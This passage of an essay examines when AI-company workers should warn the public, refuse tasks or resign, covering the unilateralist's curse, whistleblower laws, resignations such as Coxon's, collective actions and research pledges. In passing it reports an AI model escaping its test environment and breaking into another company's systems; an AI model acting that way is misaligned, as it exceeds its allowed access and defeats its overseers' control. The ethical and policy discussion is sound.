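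The sum also treats Ruth as the only person deciding. Suppose 50 insiders know a secret that would be harmful to reveal, such as a way to get a model to help make a pathogen, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly disclosing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them discloses it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse and argued that people in this position should give weight to the judgment of others who could have acted but haven't.

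Ruth could apply this by asking a colleague first. If each insider disclosed the secret only after one other person independently made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful disclosure would fall from 64 percent to about 2 percent. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because colleagues often share wrong assumptions. Checking with others can also suppress good warnings, especially at a company where most people have reasons to believe that the work is safe. Having many insiders also makes an honest warning more likely. If each of the 50 had a 2 percent chance of rightly speaking up about a real danger, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent.

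### Warning without the recipe

The calculation about 50 insiders is mainly an argument against publishing technical details. Ruth can say that her company is about to train a model it can't test properly without explaining how to build the model or get round its safeguards. If she is wrong, the company can answer her, and the harm is mostly embarrassment and delay. If she publishes instructions for misusing a model, nobody can retrieve them. She therefore needs much more confidence, and more advice from colleagues, to reveal technical details than to say that a danger exists.

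A warning without details is easy to doubt. Szilard could ask physicists in 1939 to withhold their results because they could judge the danger for themselves, but most of the public can't judge how dangerous a frontier model is. One solution is for the researcher to give the evidence to somebody who can check it in private and then vouch for the warning.

Two companies gave a warning of this kind in early December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or reveal the methods. The National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). Outsiders had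 reason to believe the warning, and attackers learned little they could use. An individual engineer would find it harder to get two governments to check her claims within days.

### The fear of looking foolish

Some researchers keep quiet because they don't want colleagues to think they are cranks. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) calls this a reputation trap. His example is cold fusion, the 1989 claim that nuclear reactions could produce useful heat near room temperature. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the result, and the subject became a joke. From then on, respectable scientists risked their reputations by examining new evidence for it, and the lack of respectable support made the subject look even worse.

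For most fringe ideas this does little damage, because science eventually picks out the few good ones. Price worries that for extreme risks this may happen too late. In 2012 he told the astronomer Martin Rees that some subjects they wanted a new research centre to study were seen as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. They hoped Cambridge's good name would make it safer for scientists to discuss those dangers.

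Cold fusion also shows why scientists have such traps. Price had bet a physicist friend a dinner that an Italian engineer's reactor would prove genuine. By the end of 2017 the engineer had dropped a lawsuit against his main backers, and neither the evidence from the case nor a demonstration in Stockholm gave Price much confidence in the reactor. He can fairly reply that checking an unlikely claim takes little effort compared with the harm of wrongly ignoring an important one. This supports investigating Ruth's concern, but it is a weaker argument for delaying a training run, which would be expensive.

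AI risk is a much more respectable topic than it was in 2012. Turing Award winners and chief executives now discuss extinction in public, so a researcher who mentions it doesn't automatically look like a crank. But researchers may still feel pressure to sound reasonable. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted colleagues to speak out in September 2026, wrote in a post that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). This is one man's account, though it resembles Nathan and Hyams's suspicion that scientists hide their concerns from one another. If Coxon is right, outsiders may underestimate how worried these people are.

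### Paying people not to criticise

Until 2024, money was a more direct obstacle at OpenAI. Departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI withdrew them and he kept his shares. Until then, the public had heard only from former employees who were willing to risk their shares or had found a way to speak without breaking their agreements.

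In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

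The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Their proposal was therefore close to De George's second and third conditions, but they added someone outside the company to hear the complaint. It was more modest than the title suggests, because they didn't claim a right to publish whatever they liked.

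Employees may still have reason to keep quiet. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive a few weeks after she opposed a product launch and warned about risks to children. OpenAI denied any connection and said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she rejects. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty itself signals to the remaining staff that speaking up is risky, since retaliation is so hard to prove.

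### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, which works reasonably well for fraud. But a company that trains a dangerous model may be breaking no law, so an employee who reports the danger may have no protection.

Sayidali and colleagues give an example from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If an employee had foreseen this and told the government, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her from being fired. A federal law protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government.

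| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with power to act |
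| New York Labor Law section 740 | Private-sector employees, former employees and some contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, normally after trying to tell the employer |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of certain EU laws | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
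| The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees of AI companies | Lawbreaking, security weaknesses, or a substantial and specific danger | The employer, federal authorities and Congress |

SB 53 partly closes the gap, because an employee can report a danger even if the company has broken no law. But the danger must still meet California's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and the law covers only some employees. It probably wouldn't protect Ruth, because she maintains software and doesn't assess risks, even though she was the person who knew about the logs. A safety evaluator would have a much better claim. SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

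Ruth would be better off in New York, where the danger doesn't have to be catastrophic and her job title doesn't matter. To be protected in Europe, she would have to report a breach of the law, but a company that ignored a serious danger might be in breach of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European directive can also protect someone who goes to the public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if she reasonably believes the danger is imminent. The American laws in the table cover reports to an employer or a government, so an engineer who posts her concerns online can't count on their protection.

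In May 2025, a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* publicised a letter of support from 22 groups, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still considering the defence bill in early December 2026, The Washington Sun reported, and federal law still had no protection specifically for AI workers.

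Safety regulation would also narrow the gap by making more dangers illegal. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Ruth could then report her concern to someone on site who was qualified to assess it and didn't work for her employer.

### Hubinger, Marks and their critics

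In September 2026 two serving Anthropic employees warned the public under their own names. VandeHei and Allen report that Evan Hubinger, replying to Coxon's post, gave his estimate of more than 10 percent and agreed that people at Anthropic sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

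Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan notes that Marks was writing in a personal capacity.

Neither man published a dangerous detail or, apparently, any confidential document, so their warnings were safe to share but hard to check. VandeHei and Allen thought it would be reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models, but also called the warnings impossible to validate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast. His statement that Anthropic had no plan is more useful as evidence, because he is in a good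 position to know whether one exists and outsiders can ask the company to produce it.

Some critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would hold back smaller competitors. That could explain some corporate statements, but it is a poor explanation of Hubinger's and Marks's, because the controversy could have cost them a good deal of money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded by calling for the sale to be paused.

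Others thought the two men were sincere but wrong. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the fears as a "doom loop". His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, though that doesn't make him wrong. The AI researcher Gary Marcus worried about cyberattacks and disinformation but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, however, called a 10 percent risk of extinction "not unreasonable", and Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. De George's fourth condition seems to require more agreement than these experts show, but their disagreement gives the public good reason to want the question investigated.

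Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security might be a more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future, so this isn't really an argument against Hubinger. Another security specialist pointed out that existing defences weren't built for thousands of AI agents working together without rest.

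Both warnings were vague about the remedy. Emily Forlini made this complaint about Coxon in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026), and it applies to his colleagues' posts too. People can't act on a probability of extinction unless someone tells them what would lower it. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the danger comes from one kind of system, AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks the companies could stop building them and lose almost no revenue. He is probably too optimistic about that, since customers increasingly want agents that can work alone for long periods. But his proposal is specific enough for an insider to confirm or correct, which would be more informative than another estimate of the probability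 of extinction.

Newport was angriest that people could say such things about their work and keep doing it. By De George's test, Hubinger and Marks did at least as much as anyone could require of them. Davis's test is stricter if training these models is wrong, because an employee who warns the public but stays in the job still contributes to the next model. Hubinger could answer that his job is to make the models safer, but an engineer who makes them more powerful would need a different answer.

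## When should an AI worker refuse or resign, and what has it achieved?

An engineer who can't justify making models more powerful can stop doing that work without leaving the company. The mildest step is to decline one task. If Ruth tells her manager that she won't switch off the safety team's logs, she risks an awkward meeting and perhaps a worse performance review. He can ask a colleague that afternoon, but he would be asking for something Ruth has just called wrong, and the colleague may want to know why she refused.

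If Ruth objects to the whole training run, she could ask to move to another team. She would keep her salary and shares, and everyone could treat the move as a change of interests. If she resigns quietly, she loses much more, including her income, any shares that aren't yet hers to keep, and her view of what happens inside the company. Yet a quiet resignation may put no more pressure on the company than a transfer, since it looks as if she found a better job. If she resigns publicly, outsiders learn why she left, but future employers learn it too.

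Engineers have the most leverage when they threaten to leave together. One engineer's departure from a team of 2,000 might delay a two-year project by about nine hours. If 200 left at once and the company couldn't replace them, the rest would need another 81 days. The main difficulty is getting 200 people to trust one another, but if they can make the threat credible, they may never have to carry it out, so each can lose less than by resigning alone.

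### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the best-known account of this choice. People unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or try to change it by complaining ("voice"). Leaving is simpler, but complaining tells managers what is wrong. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work.

Resignations can weaken the pressure on an organization to change, because the people who leave may be those most willing to speak up. Hirschman observed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries, while public money made up for the lost revenue. A frontier AI developer with eager investors and plenty of applicants could similarly lose its most worried staff without suffering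 much.

Managers can easily ignore complaints from people who will never leave. Hirschman drew on an account of American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues tolerated them as the official doubters. The doubters felt they had done their duty by speaking, and everyone else learned to discount their objections in advance.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, similarly recalls that the company's leaders were good at listening to everyone, agreeing and then doing nothing. New York Magazine interviewed him and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews.

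Hirschman also saw why it is hard to leave an organisation that endangers everybody. A railway customer can avoid late trains by hiring a lorry, but Ruth would still be exposed to a dangerous model after resigning. She may decide that the worse things get, the more important it is to stay. She will sometimes be right, but this reasoning can also keep her there indefinitely, because each new bad sign becomes another reason to stay.

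The interviews suggest that this reasoning is partly emotional. Jacob Coxon described staying at a lab as a way to cope with feeling powerless, because people feel a little safer when they can watch the next model take shape. One of the eight compared leaving to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nothing now, and asking who would protect him. Someone who stays to have influence should therefore be able to name a decision she has changed.

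### What the law lets people refuse

In some other jobs, the law lets people refuse a task without putting their careers at risk. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets doctors, nurses and midwives with a conscientious objection refuse to take part in an abortion, unless the woman needs it to save her life or prevent grave permanent injury. In America, federal laws dating from 1973 forbid many hospitals that receive public money to punish staff who refuse, on religious or moral grounds, to help with abortions or sterilisations.

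These rights are narrower than they look. Two Catholic midwives who coordinated a labour ward in Glasgow objected to supervising colleagues who cared for abortion patients. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against them because the Act covers only hands-on participation. A similar law for AI might protect a researcher who refuses to launch a dangerous training run but not Ruth, who maintains the software the run depends on, and much of the work at a frontier developer is as indirect as hers.

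American soldiers can apply for a discharge or for non-combat duties as conscientious objectors. They have to convince the military that they sincerely object, on religious or moral grounds, to war in any form. A chaplain, a mental health professional and an investigating officer interview them. While an application is pending, commanders are supposed to assign duties that conflict as little as possible with the soldier's beliefs. But in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held that objecting to one particular war isn't enough. Most worried AI researchers would fail an equivalent test, because they object to a particular way of building AI and would be happy to work on other systems, such as a model that reads X-rays.

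An American AI company can generally dismiss an employee for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including her refusal to do a lawful task. But many states protect people who refuse to break the law, and federal rules sometimes let workers refuse a job that could kill or seriously injure them, though not one that endangers only the public. Employers must also make reasonable allowance for religious beliefs, which can include deeply held moral ones. An engineer could try to use this rule, but a company that exists to train frontier models might reply that it has no other work for her.

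AI workers arguably should have more protection than that. The law limits a doctor's right to refuse because a patient may go without treatment. When a pretraining researcher refuses, the main harm is usually a delay for her employer. Legislators would still need exceptions, since an engineer who refused to fix a security flaw could put people in danger. They would also have to define which tasks people may refuse, and experts disagree about which AI work is dangerous.

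### Refusing together

Without legal protection, AI workers have relied on acting in large groups. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

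This is probably the clearest case of workers changing an AI company's decision, but they didn't stop Maven. The Pentagon used other contractors, including Palantir, and expanded the programme. The employees also had no way to enforce the public commitment they had won, and in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles. Its executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

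Technology workers had lost much of their power by 2024. That April, employees occupied Google offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people within days and about 50 in all, by the organisers' count, and kept the contract. It said they had disrupted their colleagues' work. Far fewer people joined the sit-ins than the Maven campaign, in which thousands had mostly just signed a letter, and the sit-ins gave Google grounds to dismiss them. Large layoffs across the industry had also made technology workers easier to replace.

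The most successful threat to leave an AI company was aimed at reinstating its chief executive, not at refusing dangerous work. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. Altman returned in under a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

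The OpenAI case shows how much power frontier AI workers have when nearly all of them act together. They can also use that power against oversight, as they did here, because the board's job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' returns. Some employees admired Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

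OpenAI's staff risked little when they threatened to quit in November 2023, because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Staff who wanted dangerous work to stop couldn't rely on a similar offer, because a rival that hired them all would presumably want them to do the same work.

### Leaving alone

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had jointly led the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Leike said the team sometimes struggled to get what it needed. His post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). OpenAI broke up his team, and within two weeks Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same research.

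Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years of working on safety there. He was terrified by the pace of development and called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble. He emphasised competition more than OpenAI's faults, since a lab that wants to be careful still has rivals who may cut corners. Nolan (2025) placed him among several former employees who had criticised the company. Adler went on to write about AI safety independently.

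Jeff Wu, another of the eight interviewees, spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on superalignment. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. In his account, OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic talked about the risks but needed to believe that its competitors were evil. Both companies concluded that they should keep building.

Hirschman described a similar problem among customers. When every firm's product has the same fault, dissatisfied customers move from one firm to another, and each firm replaces the customers it loses with its rivals' unhappy ones, so no firm has much reason to fix the fault. Leike, Wu and Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Their moves may have deprived OpenAI of good researchers and rewarded a company they thought safer. But changing employers doesn't help much if the fault is the race itself.

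Two more researchers left in February 2026, during a week in which Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025. Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* lists his earlier work, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first safety cases, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. His resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't describe an incident or ask for any particular change, so Anthropic had nothing specific to accept or reject.

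Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in a New York Times essay. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that she had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's advertising plans. People tell ChatGPT very private things, and she feared that it could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand (CNN, 2026). Her warning was about a particular decision that readers could judge for themselves, rather than about extinction, but OpenAI went ahead with advertising.

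Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, left in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but thought OpenAI had rushed the agreement without properly considering surveillance of Americans and weapons that can kill without human approval. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it kept the agreement. Altman told other employees who raised concerns about military work, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Decoder.

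David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), explained his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026. In three and a half years at the company, he had led work on its framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier releases (不懂经). He made one of the most practical criticisms, objecting to a culture of constant sprints in which the company releases a model, finds the problems and then adds protections.

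Robinson argued that frontier developers should operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. Ruth's shortcut is that sort of mistake, and in such an organisation she couldn't have turned off a safety team's records by herself. He and his colleagues had been too busy with the next release to think much about such basic changes.

Most of these people have not said how much money they gave up. All of them lost their access to unreleased models and their say, however small, in later decisions. Robinson also lost the job of writing the safety reports that outsiders rely on.

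### Jacob Coxon

Coxon reached a far larger audience. He is a 27-year-old from Britain who studied mathematics and joined OpenAI in 2023 to do pretraining research. He told New York Magazine that the job at first felt like any other mathematical research and that he was content to leave the philosophy and strategy to other people.

By the end, Coxon was frightened of the models he expected to train next. Researchers still had to supply the ideas and supervise AI systems closely, but he thought a later generation of models might have equally good ideas and be able to do good research on its own when told to. Then he discussed the coming year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. As he remembers it, some of the people involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, let alone international cooperation. He decided that he didn't want to take part and would resign, and that he would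 probably tell everyone why, though he had no idea what to do after that.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and posted seven messages on X, which are reproduced in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He believed people at Anthropic had, but felt obliged to build it first because they didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly.

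Coxon had two objections to this. Trying to solve alignment at top speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better course existed, and he didn't think anyone had it. He also questioned the companies' right to decide, writing that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". The second objection resembles Häggström's argument about consent, and it would hold however careful Anthropic was.

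Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made them more likely. He also said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Critics' complaint that he offered no remedy is therefore slightly unfair, but he didn't explain who would impose the ban or how anyone would check compliance.

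In his last message, he asked his colleagues whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He also asked whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Although he had resigned, he was asking his colleagues to speak up and never asked them to resign. Fortune (2026) nevertheless took the message as a call to follow his lead.

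Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. Those shares were probably worth a lot, since the company was about to sell shares to the public. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which answers the suspicion that such warnings are advertising. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company too.

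Coxon's short time at Anthropic drew the most criticism. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could be so sure after "six weeks on the job". The Daily Wire put his time there at five months at most and called him an entry-level employee. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) mentions a report that he started in July. Coxon's own figure of four months fits the May start in the Chinese account.

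Four months is too short to judge a company's whole safety culture, and Coxon didn't quite claim to have done so. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. His statement that Anthropic was not acting responsibly is therefore weaker than it sounds, since he was condemning the race and not any particular shortcut. Hubinger and Marks confirmed his claims about what researchers believe, which he based on three years at two companies.

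Forlini reports that the journalist Ian Krietzberg thought Coxon wasn't really blowing the whistle, since he revealed no private information about the practices that worried him. According to Gizmodo, Coxon acknowledged that he was disclosing no secrets about what AI leaders believe. His resignation is better described as a refusal to continue, with his reasons made public. It shows that someone who did the work thought it was wrong and gave up money to stop doing it.

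According to paddo, the first message had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's. Sharma's letter had reached roughly a million. The 169 million includes every time the message appeared on a screen, so it overstates how many people read it.

Lichtenberg doubts that the argument explains the difference, because more senior people had already made it. Coxon's timing was better. AI systems had broken into real companies that summer, and most Americans had turned against new data centres. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Both true and false claims can spread this way, so the size of the audience isn't evidence that Coxon was right.

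### What changed afterwards

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on slowing AI development. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But as paddo points out, they agreed mainly about the danger. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing development did not mean halting training.

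Coxon's resignation may not have prompted Amodei's essay, because other people at the companies were already moving in that direction. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. Hours before the resignation, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wondered publicly whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Employees had also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. Coxon probably made it easier for colleagues to speak and harder for executives to stay silent, but there is no good evidence that he changed what either company trained.

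The same is true of most individual resignations. OpenAI broke up Leike's team, kept its advertising after Hitzig left and kept its Pentagon agreement after Kalinowski left. Kokotajlo has the best claim to have changed a company's policy, because OpenAI withdrew its terms for departing staff after he refused them and journalists reported it. That change affected what former employees could say, but not how OpenAI built its models.

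People who leave can also start new organisations. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, founded AVERI to promote independent audits of AI companies because he didn't think they should audit themselves. A researcher can't do that credibly while working for one of the companies. The departure with the largest consequences was probably the one that produced Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). They gained far more influence than they could have had by staying, but they also added another competitor to the AI race.

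### Who is left behind?

A commenter under the online essay *Do you work at an AI lab?* put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50 percent but still argued against quitting. As in George's case, the replacement would have fewer qualms, so the commenter thought worried staff should stay until many of them could press their employers for a pause. Another suggestion in the discussion was a strike to demand that the company move from capabilities to alignment. The reply was that a strike now would just get people fired.

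Some evidence supports the worry about who remains. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16 in several months. Suppose 20 of those 30 would have opposed a risky release. If all 14 who left were among them, only 6 of the remaining 16 would oppose it. Opponents would have gone from a majority of the team to a minority without anyone changing their mind.

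The objection is much weaker for someone like Coxon. A pretraining researcher who keeps improving models contributes just as much to the danger whether or not it frightens her. Her concern helps only if she acts on it, by refusing tasks, arguing with managers or joining others in a threat.

Coxon's case also suggests that people who leave and people who stay can help each other. He could speak freely, but outsiders had reason to doubt a 27-year-old with four months at Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks could vouch for much of what he wrote because they still worked there. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers as leading a revolt inside their own companies, which they could not have done if they had all resigned with Coxon.

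Whether to refuse tasks or resign depends on the job. A researcher whose work mainly makes models more powerful should usually leave, or move to safety work, once she believes the project is wrongly endangering people and can't point to anything her objections have changed. A safety researcher or evaluator has a better reason to stay, as long as managers sometimes act on her findings. Before resigning, she should refuse particular tasks, such as signing a report that leaves out a dangerous result. If managers overrule her every time, staying mostly helps the company look careful.

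Workers who stay and object may be dismissed. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They also feared that the company might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies this and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

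## What have researchers' open letters and pledges committed them to, and were they kept?

A thousand researchers who sign the same letter are much harder for a company to dismiss than one who objects alone. Signing also demands much less of a researcher than resigning, so a signature means little until we know what it commits the signatory to do. The simplest test is to ask who has to act. Signatories of a self-binding pledge promise to act themselves, as the physicists who refused missile-defence money in the 1980s did, and outsiders can later check whether they kept their word. "A Right to Warn" was instead a public appeal for AI companies to act, and the signatories of an appeal can hardly break their word.

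### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to "join with the members of this committee in voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment, those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would splice in DNA from animal viruses.

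The letter was partly an appeal, since it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to consider writing safety rules. But its authors included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique and could have done some of these experiments that summer. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium. It lasted seven months, until about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with precautions that depended on how dangerous an experiment seemed.

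The moratorium was unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories had the skills and materials to do the experiments, and biologists would know whether their work fell under one of the two types it covered. A result was of little use to them unless they published it, but publishing would reveal the violation, and NIH could cut off their grants. They also knew the wait would probably be short, because the letter called for the conference that ended the moratorium.

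There was also very little money at stake, since Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, wasn't founded until 1976. NIH had binding rules by early 1977, but researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a loop of bacterial DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. They destroyed the clones.

James Watson, who signed the letter, later thought the moratorium was a mistake because the feared hazards never appeared. Even if he was right, the moratorium only delayed a few experiments by seven months. An AI company would lose much more by stopping for that long, and it can profit from a forbidden experiment without publishing anything.

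### What AI researchers have promised

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on extreme risks, brought AI researchers to the Asilomar conference centre in California. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of participants. More than a thousand AI researchers signed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI. One principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that AI that improves itself must be subject to strict safety and control measures.

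None of the Asilomar AI principles specifies what a signatory will do or how anyone would check. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI was starting to help build its successors across the industry. The principle on self-improvement calls for "strict safety and control measures", so whether the companies have broken it depends on what counts as "strict", and each company can decide that for itself.

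The same charity's 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons was much clearer. More than 2,400 people and 160 organisations promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that choose and kill people without human control. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis and Elon Musk signed as individuals.

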